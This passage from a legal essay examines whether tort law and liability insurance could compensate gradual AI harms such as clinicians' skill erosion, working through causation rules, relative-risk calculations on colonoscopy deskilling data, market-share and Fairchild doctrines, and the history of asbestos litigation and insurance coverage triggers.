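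Careless publishers have similar protection, even when readers are badly hurt. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate mushrooms they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. It ruled that product liability did not apply to the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts because the fear of lawsuits would discourage publishing. When the harm is only financial, courts also apply the limits on economic loss. Ramakrishnan discusses *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly approved a company's books and a lender that relied on their report could not recover its money.

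Courts have not settled how much of this protection covers AI. The court in *Winter* accepted that an aviation chart can be a defective product, because a pilot uses it as a tool, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms from a photograph resembles both the chart and the encyclopedia in some ways. The reasons for protecting publishers also apply less well to a company whose product writes a new answer for each user, because there is no author whom liability might frighten into silence, although users have their own interest in receiving information. The fact that chatbots produce sentences, as books do, is not enough reason to give them the full protection of books.

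## Proving that AI caused a gradual loss

A claimant whose loss counts as an injury must also prove that an AI product caused it. This is often easy after an accident. A cyclist, for example, doesn't need an expert to show that a fall broke his arm. When a loss builds up over years, the claimant must show that AI can cause such a loss, that it caused hers, and which company's AI did so. Courts have found ways around the last requirement, mostly in drug and asbestos cases, but these work best when the type of product that caused the harm is already clear, and with AI it usually isn't.

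### Whether AI can cause the loss at all

To decide whether an exposure can cause a disease, a question lawyers call general causation, judges look to epidemiology, the study of illness in populations. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, lists the factors that epidemiologists weigh, including a strong association, a larger effect at larger doses, a plausible mechanism, the same result from other researchers, and what happens when exposure stops. No formula combines these factors, and an exposure may be a cause even when some are absent.

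The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is still thin by these standards. A study that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests a plausible mechanism, as it found that doctors' eyes move less when AI marks growths on the screen. But the Norwegian colonoscopy trial did not reproduce the decline that Budzyń and colleagues reported from Poland.

An American judge might not let a jury hear about the Polish study. Green and colleagues report that in 1989 a federal court in Michigan refused to let an expert rely on a study whose authors had said that their results needed independent confirmation. The Polish researchers have said something similar about their results.

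In other respects, courts are easier to satisfy than scientists. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court quoted a Scottish judge's observation that a civil court can treat something as proved if it is slightly more likely than not, whereas a scientist would take that as a reason to start further research. AI's effects are also easier to test than those of asbestos. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that scientists cannot ethically give people a suspected poison, so they mostly have to observe people who were exposed anyway. Researchers can give an AI tool to some classes or clinics at random, however, and education researchers already do. General causation may therefore be the easiest of the three problems to solve for skill erosion, given a few more years of trials.

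### From the group to one claimant

Even a perfect trial could not show whether AI had caused a particular doctor's or patient's loss. Epidemiologists study whether something can cause a disease, not whether it caused one person's disease, so courts have had to find their own ways to apply this evidence to individuals. Many use the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not exposed.

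Suppose 100 in every 1,000 unexposed people fall ill, and 150 in every 1,000 exposed people. The RR is 1.5. Of the 150, about 100 would have fallen ill anyway and the exposure accounts for the other 50, so the chance that it caused any one person's illness is a third. In general,

*probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR*

A civil claimant must show that her account is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. The probability that an exposure caused her harm is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk, so she needs an RR above 2. Smokers with lung cancer easily meet this standard, because their RR is about 10, which gives a probability of about 90%. Some American courts treat an RR of 2 as a minimum, while others accept a lower one if the claimant has further evidence.

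The Polish figures show how an effect on a group can be real while every individual claim fails. The share of patients in whom doctors working without AI detected adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If 40% of patients in both periods had at least one adenoma, the share whose adenomas the doctors missed rose from 11.6% to 17.6%. The relative risk (RR) of a miss is then 17.6 / 11.6, or about 1.52, and the probability that deskilling caused any given miss is 0.52 / 1.52, or about 34%. In every 1,000 patients, the doctors would have missed adenomas in 176, 60 of them because of deskilling. None of the 176 could show that deskilling probably caused her miss, so all of their claims would fail.

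This calculation assumes that AI caused the whole fall in detection and never prevented a miss. It treats all the patients and doctors as alike. It also assumes that deskilling acts independently of other causes, which would be wrong if it mainly affected doctors who were already tired. (Smoking and asbestos interact in this way. Each raises the risk of lung cancer by a factor of 10 and 5 respectively, but together they raise it by 50 to 60.)

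The result is most sensitive to the assumed 40%, because nobody knows how many of the Polish patients had adenomas:

| Patients with an adenoma | Missed before AI | Missed afterwards | RR | Probability that deskilling caused a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 5.6% | 11.6% | 2.07 | 52% |
| 40% | 11.6% | 17.6% | 1.52 | 34% |
| 45% | 16.6% | 22.6% | 1.36 | 27% |
| 54% | 25.6% | 31.6% | 1.23 | 19% |

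The patients would win if fewer than 34.4% of the Polish patients had an adenoma, but figures from other clinics make that look unlikely. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* reports that doctors in its trial found adenomas in 42% of patients, and cites an Italian trial in which the rate was 40% without AI and 54% with it. The share of patients who have an adenoma must be at least as high as the share in whom doctors find one, so it was at least 54% in the Italian AI group. However, patients differ between clinics, and the Polish patients may have been healthier.

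The size of the fall is also uncertain. Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the 40% assumption and the earlier detection rate held fixed, the probability of causation would lie between 12% and 48%, so a patient would narrowly lose even at the top of the range.

### Evidence about the individual

A claimant can rule out other causes to show that causation is more likely in her case than the group average suggests. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which genes cause half of the ordinary cases. A claimant who proves that genes did not cause hers may need a relative risk of only 1.5.

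The same reasoning could help a colonoscopy patient win her case. Suppose half of the misses before AI happened because the bowel was not clean enough for the doctor to see properly, and deskilling added misses only among patients with clean bowels. If a patient's record shows that her bowel was clean, ordinary causes account for 5.8 misses per 100 patients and deskilling for 6.0. The probability that deskilling caused the miss in her case rises to 51%, so she wins. Norway's national endoscopy registry, which Pedersen and colleagues used, includes a cleanliness score for each examination.

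The average may also hide large differences between people. An RR of 1.5 could mean that everyone's risk rose by half, or that it rose fivefold for one person in ten and barely at all for the rest. In the second case, claimants who could show that they belonged to the vulnerable tenth would have an 80% probability of causation. Data on each doctor might help, but they are noisy. In the Norwegian trial, one experienced doctor found polyps in 36.1% of patients before AI and 28.5% after its removal, while another's rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. A patient of the first doctor would rely on that doctor's figures, and the defendant would reply that the drop could be due to chance.

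Labor displacement can be much harder to prove for an individual, even when the effect on the group is large. Suppose 400 graduates apply for 100 jobs, and AI reduces the number of jobs by a fifth, to 80. The number of rejected graduates rises only from 300 to 320. The relative risk of rejection is 1.07, so the chance that AI caused any one rejection is about 6%. A translator whose agency told her in a letter that software had replaced her does not have this difficulty. The developer could still argue that the agency would have closed her position two years later. In that case, AI only brought the loss forward, and the damages would cover two years instead of a career.

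The more-likely-than-not rule produces errors in both directions. A company whose product has a relative risk of 2.1 pays for every case, including the 48% it did not cause, while one whose product has a relative risk of 1.9 pays for none. For gradual AI harms, the errors will mostly favor the defendant, because these losses have many ordinary causes and the modest risk that AI adds will rarely double the total. In Shavell's terms, the developer then leaves the harm out of its calculation, however many people suffer it.

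### The patient's easier target

A patient whose doctor missed an adenoma that became cancer would probably sue the doctor or the hospital rather than the AI developer. She would need to show that a competent doctor would have seen the adenoma and that removing it would have prevented the cancer. She would not need to show why her doctor missed it, so she would not have to mention deskilling. A slow loss of skill across a profession can therefore reach the courts as a series of ordinary malpractice claims by individual patients.

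This helps some patients but gives the developer little reason to act. Competent doctors miss growths too, so many patients would fail to prove carelessness. If the hospital lost and tried to recover the money from the developer, it would have to prove that the AI had weakened its doctor's skills, and it would face the 34% problem again. A patient who accused the hospital of letting its doctors' skills fade would face the same problem.

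### Losses that come in degrees

The radiologist who lost a job offer because she could no longer read mammograms well without AI may find it easier to prove causation than the patient, because a skill can decline by degrees, whereas an adenoma is either missed or not. English law treats these two kinds of harm differently. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips contrasted cancers, which are no more severe when the exposure that caused them was greater, with "divisible" conditions such as industrial deafness and the lung disease silicosis, which get worse with every further exposure.

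For a divisible condition, the claimant need only show that the defendant materially contributed to it. The rule comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which a steelworker had breathed silica dust from two sources and his employer was at fault for only one. Later courts have made each defendant pay for its own share, even where the division is, in Lord Phillips's words, "rough and ready".

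Suppose the radiologist once found 88% of cancers unaided and now finds 76%, and an expert attributes four of the twelve percentage points to age and eight to disuse. If she had used two companies' systems for three years each, a court could hold each company responsible for four points, or a third of her loss. She would not have to prove a relative risk above 2. This assumes that the court accepts her lost skill as an injury and that the companies were at fault. Because the loss can be divided in this way, deafness is a better model for skill erosion than cancer is.

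### Sindell and market shares

Sometimes a claimant knows what harmed her but not who made it. Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. Sindell later developed a tumor and blamed the drug. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, pharmacists had dispensed whichever brand was in stock, and the manufacturers had no records of who took it.

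In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a rule from an earlier case in which two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third man. Since nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, each hunter had to pay unless he could prove the shot was not his. The court declined to apply this rule unchanged, because only five of the 200 DES makers were before it and quite possibly none of them had made the DES that Sindell's mother took. By four votes to three, it adapted the rule. If a claimant sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it had not made the dose. One company had already been dismissed from the case after showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

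The Supreme Court of California soon limited market-share liability. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), it held that 10% of the national market was not a substantial share. Three years later, in *Brown v. Superior Court*, it ruled that each company owes only its market share of the damages, so a claimant who sues makers of 70% of the market recovers at most 70%. Most American courts have refused to extend the theory to asbestos products, which vary in how dangerous they are.

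AI products vary too. A chatbot that writes a student's essay and one that asks her questions until she writes it herself may have opposite effects on her skills, so a developer's market share is a poor measure of how much harm it did. Market-share liability would fit a narrow class of similar tools better. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study that found only minor differences between companies' AI colonoscopy systems. The parties would also dispute how to measure the market, since a company could have many users who rarely use its product.

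The bigger obstacle is that *Sindell* addresses only which manufacturer was responsible. The vaginal cancer that DES causes in young women is so rare without the drug that its presence points to the cause. Lawyers call this a signature disease. Dividing the damages by market share made sense because some manufacturer's DES had very probably caused the cancer. A faded skill does not point to AI in the same way, and dividing the damages among AI developers would not show that any of them had caused the loss.

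### Fairchild and the increase in risk

British courts faced a similar problem of proof with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that is nearly always due to asbestos. A man who had breathed asbestos at two workplaces could prove that both employers had been careless, but not which one's fibers had caused the disease, so under the ordinary rule he would have lost against both.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords let workers with asbestos-related disease win by proving that an employer had materially increased their risk. Under Lord Bingham's conditions, each employer had to have breached a duty to protect the worker from that danger, asbestos at work had to be the only realistic cause of the disease, and the worker had to be unable to prove more because of the limits of science.

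In *Sienkiewicz*, Enid Costello had breathed asbestos at a factory and, like everyone else, in the general atmosphere. The factory increased her exposure by only 18%. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, her RR was 1.18 and the probability that the factory caused her disease was about 15%. Her employer argued that she needed an RR above 2, but the Supreme Court disagreed and her family won full damages. The colonoscopy patient would recover nothing, even though the probability of causation in that case is about twice as high.

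The courts have kept this exception small. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby had lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was to blame, and it did not overturn that result in *Fairchild*. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. According to *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the Lords narrowly refused in *Gregg* to extend liability for increased risk to medical negligence in general.

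A radiologist who used two companies' systems resembles the *Fairchild* workers in that she may be unable to say which system did the damage. But her decline could also be due to age, poor sleep or a different mix of patients, which makes her case look more like *Wilsher*. The *Fairchild* exception would not fit her case unless researchers found a pattern of errors that only reliance on AI produces. It fits a missed adenoma even less well, because *Gregg* is also an obstacle.

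### Paying for a probability

Proportionate damages are a compromise between paying everything and paying nothing. In *Barker*, the Lords held that an employer liable under *Fairchild* should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. This would have left victims to bear the shares of bankrupt companies. Within three months Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma, so any employer responsible for that disease must now pay in full. Proportionate damages survive for other diseases, and in 2016 the Court of Appeal applied them in the case of a lung cancer victim who had worked for several employers.

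Some American states allow a form of proportionate damages in malpractice cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court of Massachusetts let the family of a man whose doctor had failed to diagnose his stomach cancer recover for his lost chance of survival, which the jury had put at 37.5%. The court limited its ruling to medical malpractice. Green and colleagues wrote in 2011 that courts had not adopted proportionate damages in cases about toxic substances, although the judge Richard Posner, among others, had argued for them.

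Suppose 1,000 colonoscopy patients each suffer a loss of $300,000 after a miss, and deskilling caused 34% of the misses. Under the ordinary rule, the developer pays nothing. Under a proportionate rule, each patient receives $102,000 and the developer pays $102 million, equal to the harm that deskilling caused. This would restore the correct incentive in Shavell's formula. Compensation would be less accurate, because 340 people would receive about a third of what the AI cost them and 660 would be paid for a loss it did not cause.

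The rule also needs a reliable estimate of the probability. The Polish study's interval alone would let the parties argue for any figure from $36 million to $143 million. Courts would have to set a minimum as well, because the 320 rejected graduates each have a 6% claim, and lawyers' fees would probably exceed what most of them could recover.

### One emitter's share of a global harm

Climate litigation takes the idea of shares furthest. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He said climate change was melting glaciers above his town and a swollen lake might flood his house. RWE had produced about 0.38% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions, so he asked it to pay 0.38% of the cost of protection, or roughly €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

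The first court dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, it reasoned that the flood risk would exist without RWE, and that emissions from different companies mix so thoroughly that nobody can trace a harm to any one company. The appeal court in Hamm rejected this reasoning in May 2025. RWE had called its share of emissions a drop in the ocean, and the court replied that the share should be compared with those of other emitters. By one ranking, RWE is the 42nd-largest emitter. The court also held that it did not matter that RWE's power plants were legal, because a company of its size should have followed the science and could have known of the danger since the mid-1960s.

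Lliuya still lost because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at 1%, which the judges considered too low to count as an imminent threat. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025) points out that the court's statements about liability were therefore not needed for the result and do not bind other courts.

In a court that followed Hamm, a large AI developer could not rely on the defense that its contribution was too small to matter, because its share of AI use would be far above RWE's 0.38% share of emissions. But Lliuya could calculate RWE's share of the warming because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. AI has no equivalent unit, since a million chatbot answers might mislead a town, inform it or make no difference. The German claim also rested on a rule that protects property, and a town that no longer knows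 which news to believe has not lost any property. Lliuya lost because he could link RWE to a global change but not to a sufficient danger to his own house. Similarly, the patient can link AI to a fall in detection but not to her own missed adenoma.

### Usage logs as evidence

AI use could be easier for claimants to trace than asbestos or greenhouse gases, because many AI services record which account used which model, when, and what the system produced. A radiologist's employer, for example, may have a record of every scan she read with AI. An asbestos worker, by contrast, had to reconstruct his exposure from memory and old employment records, and Sindell could not find out which company had made the drug her mother took.

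| Harm | Other likely causes | Evidence of whose product it was |
|---|---|---|
| Vaginal cancer after DES | Very few | Usually none |
| Mesothelioma | Very few | Work history, but not whose fibers caused it |
| Flooding from a melting glacier | Some, including natural hazards | Emissions figures for each company |
| Lost professional skill | Many | Detailed, if the logs survive |

The exceptions in *Sindell* and *Fairchild* dealt with cases where the type of cause was known but the responsible defendant was not. With AI, the defendants may be known but not whether their products caused the loss. Logs can show that a writer used three chatbots over six years and how much of her work each one did, but not how well she would write today without them. Estimating that still requires a comparison with similar people, and the formula then applies to her as it does to the colonoscopy patients.

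Logs could make the comparison much better, though. Researchers with access to them could test whether people who rely more on AI lose more skill, which is the dose-response evidence epidemiologists look for. Some products could record unaided performance directly. For example, in a claim over the mammogram system's design, the radiologist might propose that it hide its marks on every tenth scan. That design would also give a court a six-year record of her ability.

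The records needed to prove causation may be scattered or missing. A worker may use one model through her employer, another on her phone and a third inside a word processor whose maker rents it from another company. Tran notes that when a firm builds a medical chatbot on another company's freely available model, the firm's responsibility is fairly clear but the model developer's is unsettled. If the firm runs the model on its own computers, the developer has no logs of its use. Companies also delete logs, partly to protect users' privacy. Courts can order them to stop, as a federal judge did with OpenAI in a copyright case in May 2025, but such orders come after someone has sued. By the time a person notices a loss of skill, the records of her first years of using AI may be gone.

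Developers would use the logs too. If a student claims that a chatbot kept her from learning to write, the developer might read her own requests out in court, including those where the chatbot offered to help her plan an essay and she told it to write the whole thing.

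## Harm that surfaces decades later: asbestos

Asbestos is the best evidence that liability law and insurance can pay for slow harm. It is a heat-resistant mineral that builders once used widely in insulation, cement, paint and tiles. Workers who breathed the dust felt little at first, but years later many developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that makes breathing difficult, or a cancer such as mesothelioma. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a report by the American research institute RAND, puts the typical delay at about 40 years.

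Courts had designed their rules for accidents and had to change several before these workers could collect compensation. Judges made most of these changes, state by state, over decades. Kenneth Abraham, a scholar of insurance law, argues in *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* that the result was as important as the arrival of negligence in the nineteenth century.

### From the first cases to *Borel*

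Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified in a deposition that at the end of a day he blew the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed that it dissolved in the lungs. In 1964 a doctor told him that his X-rays looked cloudy and advised him to avoid asbestos as much as he could. A biopsy in 1969 showed asbestosis, and in 1970 surgeons removed a lung and found mesothelioma. He died before his case came to trial.

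Medical researchers had known of the danger since before Borel started work. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that ruled on his case, traced the history in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). An English doctor described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924, and by the mid-1930s experts universally accepted the hazard. In 1938 the U.S. Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories and urged precautions. In other early lawsuits, according to RAND, workers' lawyers produced evidence that several large manufacturers had known of the danger in the 1930s and hidden it from their employees.

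The court upheld a jury's verdict against the manufacturers under strict liability. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the ruling, the products were unreasonably dangerous because the manufacturers had neither tested them for harmful effects nor acted on research that had been public for over 30 years. Nobody could tell which exposure had made Borel ill, so the court held each company liable for the whole loss. This is one of several ways courts have relaxed the rules on causation in asbestos cases.

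This ruling came 49 years after the first English case. Workers' compensation had kept many employees out of court. Early claims against manufacturers were expensive because each needed scientific evidence about the disease and proof of whose product the worker had handled. Lawyers made the claims affordable by bringing them in bulk. They arranged medical screenings near workplaces, filed claims for everyone who showed signs of exposure, and negotiated for hundreds of people at once.

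### When the time to sue begins

American states generally give an injured person a year or two to sue. A two-year limit that ran from Borel's first exposure would have expired in 1938, 31 years before his diagnosis. Many state courts at first counted from exposure and rejected sick workers' claims as too late. States later adopted the discovery rule, which starts the limit when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the injury.

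Under the discovery rule, the parties can still dispute what a claimant should have known. A manufacturer could argue that Borel's time limit began to run with the cloudy X-ray in 1964. The rule also made it hard for workers to decide when to sue if their scans showed scarring but they had no symptoms. In most states the time limit ran from the scan, and under traditional tort law a person could bring only one claim for one wrong. Such a worker could sue at once for a small sum and give up any claim for a later cancer, or wait and risk getting nothing.

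Many states now have a "two-disease" rule, which allows a second lawsuit if cancer develops. Courts in Massachusetts, Chicago and Baltimore opened inactive dockets, where a worker can file on time and leave the case on hold until he becomes ill. In California, the time limit for an asbestos claim does not start until the worker's ability to do his ordinary job is impaired.

California's approach would suit skill erosion better than an ordinary discovery rule. If a radiologist's score on a routine test without AI falls by two percentage points, she has arguably discovered an injury, although it is far too small to justify a lawsuit. Her time to sue might run out under an ordinary discovery rule before the decline caused her any real loss, whereas under California's rule that time would start only when she could no longer do her job properly.

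### Which year's insurer pays

Manufacturers that faced these claims turned to their insurers, whose general liability policies covered bodily injury that occurred during the policy period. The law professor John Goldberg, reviewing a later article by Abraham in Jotwell (2026), recounts that insurers had decided around 1960 to extend the standard form from one-off accidents to harm that builds up over time. In *American Home Prod. v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co* (1983), a New York federal court concluded that the 1966 wording showed an intention to cover "insidious diseases". But the form did not specify when an insidious disease occurs, and many manufacturers had changed insurers several times between a worker's first exposure and his diagnosis.

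The manufacturer Forty-Eight Insulations used asbestos in its products until 1970. It had five successive insurers from 1955 and faced more than 1,370 lawsuits by the summer of 1979. Four of the insurers argued that the injury happens when the disease becomes apparent, so only the insurer of that year pays. The fifth insurer and the manufacturer argued that it happens while the worker is breathing in the dust. The Sixth Circuit noted in *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980) that nobody wanted courts to decide from medical evidence when each worker's lungs had become diseased, because thousands of such hearings would cost too much and doctors could rarely give a date anyway.

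The Sixth Circuit ruled that the policies in force when workers were exposed to asbestos must pay for their disease. Doctors had testified that tissue damage begins soon after the first fibers reach the lungs, while the date of diagnosis depends on when a worker sees a doctor. The court also observed that a manufacturer would probably be unable to buy cover once the disease had appeared. If only the later policies counted, the manufacturer's earlier premiums would have bought it no cover for the disease.

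A year later another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, went further in *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981). Keene made asbestos insulation from 1948 to 1972 and bought policies from four insurers between 1961 and 1980. It was a defendant in more than 6,000 lawsuits, and each insurer either denied responsibility or accepted only part of it. The court reasoned that a company buys liability insurance for certainty about its future losses. If only exposure triggered coverage, Keene would have no cover for a disease that began when the company was uninsured but appeared while it was insured.

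The judges therefore held that breathing the dust, having it in the lungs and becoming visibly ill each trigger coverage, a rule lawyers call the continuous trigger. Coverage Opinions' *Happy 40th B-day To Keene* quotes their definition of bodily injury as "any part of the single injurious process" that asbestos disease involves. This definition dates "injury" earlier than the discovery rule does. The D.C. Circuit justified the difference by saying that the word serves a different purpose in an insurance policy than in a statute of limitations. In practice, both readings made sick workers more likely to be paid.

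The continuous trigger does not determine how the insurers should divide the cost. Under the "all sums" approach, the manufacturer can choose one insurer, which pays the whole claim up to its limit and then seeks contributions from the others. *Keene* allowed this, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. Under the "pro rata" approach, each insurer pays only for the years it covered. Policyholder Pulse, a law firm's blog, reports that Missouri has adopted all sums. New York courts have applied pro rata allocation, and in 2018 the state's highest court made a gas company bear the share for years in which no insurer had offered the cover. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, would generally let a policy's wording override any default rule, according to The ALI Adviser's *Allocation in Long-Tail Harm Claims Covered by Occurrence-Based Policies*.

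### One claim spread over 36 years

Suppose a worker first breathes a manufacturer's asbestos in January 1960 and leaves the trade at the end of 1975. In 1995 a doctor diagnoses asbestosis, and the worker sues the manufacturer and wins $1 million. The manufacturer had occurrence-based cover from insurer A for 1960 to 1971 and from insurer B for 1972 to 1985. Every policy it could buy after that excluded asbestos. Under the continuous trigger, the injury spans the 36 policy years from 1960 to 1995, so each year's share is $1,000,000 / 36, or $27,778.

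| Rule | Insurer A | Insurer B | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of disease only (1995) | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Exposure only, pro rata (16 years) | $750,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Continuous trigger, pro rata (36 years) | $333,333 | $388,889 | $277,778 |
| Continuous trigger, all sums | Up to $1,000,000, shared with B | Up to $1,000,000, shared with A | $0 |

The all-sums row assumes that the chosen policy's limit is high enough. If insurer A has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer must pay another $333,333 itself under pro rata allocation. Under all sums, it can claim that amount from B, which then bears the loss from A's bankruptcy.

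Deductibles can change the outcome even more. Suppose each policy has a $25,000 deductible and the court applies every one in full. Under pro rata allocation, the two insurers together then pay only $2,778 for each insured year, or about $72,000 in total. Under all sums, the manufacturer pays one deductible and collects $975,000.

If the manufacturer had bought claims-made cover throughout, the earlier 35 policies would pay nothing, because nobody made a claim while they were in force. The 1995 policy would pay the full $1 million if its retroactive date was no later than the first injury and it did not exclude asbestos, but by 1995 an insurer was very unlikely to sell such a policy to an asbestos manufacturer. Without one, the worker would depend on whatever the manufacturer still owned. Insurance Journal's *If asbestos claims were covered by claims-made instead of occurrence forms* (2007)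 concludes that insurers would probably not be paying asbestos claims today if the cover had been claims-made.

The continuous trigger also weakened policy limits. An insurer that had capped its losses at $1 million a year might have expected to pay at most $1 million for one manufacturer's product. Where courts let the manufacturer draw on the limits of 26 insured years, the manufacturer could claim up to $26 million. Goldberg notes that insurers had not foreseen liabilities on this scale when they widened the policy form.

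### What it cost and who received the money

About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States by the end of 2002, according to RAND. *Courts as Policymakers* puts the number at more than 850,000 by 2018 and gives the total cost as $70 billion. RAND had already reported that cost for 2002, so the true total must be higher by now. The American Academy of Actuaries (2007) reported estimates of $200 billion to $265 billion for the final cost.

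Less than half of the money reached victims. RAND divided the $70 billion as follows:

| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and expenses | $19 billion | 27% |
| Claimants | $30 billion | 42% |

This comes to roughly $41,000 for each person who had filed, although payments differed greatly between, say, a man dying of mesothelioma and one with no symptoms. By the late 1990s more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and many of these claimants were not yet impaired. Some defendants paid a few hundred dollars on almost any claim because fighting it would have cost more. The delay partly explains the high legal costs, since lawyers had to reconstruct decades of work history and insurers fought each other over whose policies applied.

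At least 73 companies with many asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. The best known is the Manville Corporation, the leading defendant until it filed in 1982. Its reorganization created a trust that took over the asbestos claims and let the company keep operating. Congress later amended the bankruptcy law to help other companies do the same if 75% of current claimants vote for the plan.

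A bankruptcy trust must save money for people who are not yet ill, and nobody knows how many will become ill. One study predicted almost 229,000 deaths from asbestos-related cancers between 1985 and 2009, while another predicted about 40,000 cases. The Manville trust cut its payments to 10% of a claim's agreed value in 1995 and to 5% in 2001. RAND found that many other trusts also pay only a small fraction of a claim's value. Lawyers tried to settle future claims through class actions, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected two such settlements, in 1997 and 1999.

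The bankruptcies also hurt people who had nothing to do with asbestos. RAND cites an estimate that the bankruptcies eliminated 52,000 to 60,000 jobs by September 2002, and that each displaced worker would lose $25,000 to $50,000 over a lifetime.

In Britain the losses nearly destroyed Lloyd's of London, an insurance market where wealthy individuals known as Names backed policies with everything they owned. Each year's Names usually paid the next year's Names to take over their old liabilities, so someone who joined in the 1980s could be left paying claims on a policy from the 1940s. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on the years 1988 to 1992, and American asbestos and pollution claims were a major cause. In 1996 it moved its liabilities for 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas, and a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway took over most of the remaining risk in 2007.

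### How insurers protected themselves

Insurers could not rewrite old policies, but some excluded asbestos by name in new ones. AstenJohnson, a paper-equipment manufacturer, bought $52 million of cover in 1981 and 1982 under policies that already had an exclusion, according to a federal appeals opinion published on Leagle. The parties later went to court over the exclusion.

An exclusion works only for a hazard the insurer has already noticed, so insurers use claims-made cover for the rest. Rough Notes, a trade magazine, presents claims-made cover as the industry's answer to slow harm. In 1986 the industry introduced a claims-made version of the general liability form. Insurers seeking approval for the new form told state regulators that it would not affect cover under the older policies.

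The change was incomplete. Insurers still sell ordinary businesses occurrence-based general liability cover, but the errors and omissions policies that software companies buy are now usually claims-made.

Another remedy, which Goldberg attributes to Abraham, is to sell policies lasting several years so that insurers have a reason to look further ahead. Goldberg is doubtful about how much to expect from such forecasts. He asks whether people would now blame insurers of the 1960s, or even of 1990, for failing to foresee the wildfires that climate change has brought to California. Several years would also have been too short for asbestos, because a worker exposed at the start of a five-year policy would usually still have felt well when it ended.

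### Which AI harms resemble asbestos

Abraham presents long-tail liability as a problem courts may face again with new technologies. His argument is convincing about timing, since judges have reinterpreted both time limits and insurance contracts when a disease develops slowly. It is weaker as a guide to lost skills or jobs, because nobody in *Borel*, *Forty-Eight Insulations* or *Keene* disputed that a man with asbestosis had suffered a bodily injury by the time he became ill. The courts in those cases decided who should pay for the disease and which years counted.

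The closest AI equivalent would be a gradual physical illness. Suppose psychiatrists use an AI tool to set doses of lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder that can damage the kidneys over many years. If the tool recommends slightly too much, patients may feel well for a decade before tests show chronic kidney disease. This is a bodily illness that a doctor can diagnose, and the delay would bring the discovery rule and the continuous trigger into play. But diabetes and high blood pressure also cause kidney disease, so a patient would have a harder case than a worker with mesothelioma, for which asbestos is the only known cause. Her position would be more like that of a smoker with lung cancer who had also worked with asbestos.

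Psychiatric illness and self-harm after long use of a chatbot could also be harms of this kind. SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists coverage for harm caused by AI, including suicide, among the questions courts may have to settle under general liability policies.

Skill erosion develops slowly and without symptoms, as asbestosis does, but it does not end in disease. The courts that dated the injury from first exposure relied on doctors who could describe scar tissue in a lung. A radiologist whose skills had eroded could show a falling test score, but an insurer would argue that this is neither a "bodily injury, sickness or disease" nor damage to property. Courts read unclear insurance wording in the policyholder's favor, so a judge might side with her, but she would be asking for a broader reading than Keene did.

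Regular tests taken without AI could help lawyers find claimants, as X-ray screening did for asbestos. However, a low score means little without an earlier one from the same person, whereas a single X-ray can show scars that healthy lungs do not have.

Labor displacement and epistemic degradation have less in common with asbestos injuries. A translator usually knows when she has lost her job, so she needs neither the discovery rule nor the continuous trigger. When a town's news is unreliable, no resident has an injury that a doctor could diagnose.

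### What old policies might still owe

Insurers sold many policies before they began to exclude AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that existing policies cover AI liability "silently", because they don't exclude it. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), lawyers at an American firm, likewise apply older types of policy to bodily injuries that involve AI. If such an injury began before an exclusion took effect, then judging by the asbestos cases, insurers may still have to pay under the earlier policies.

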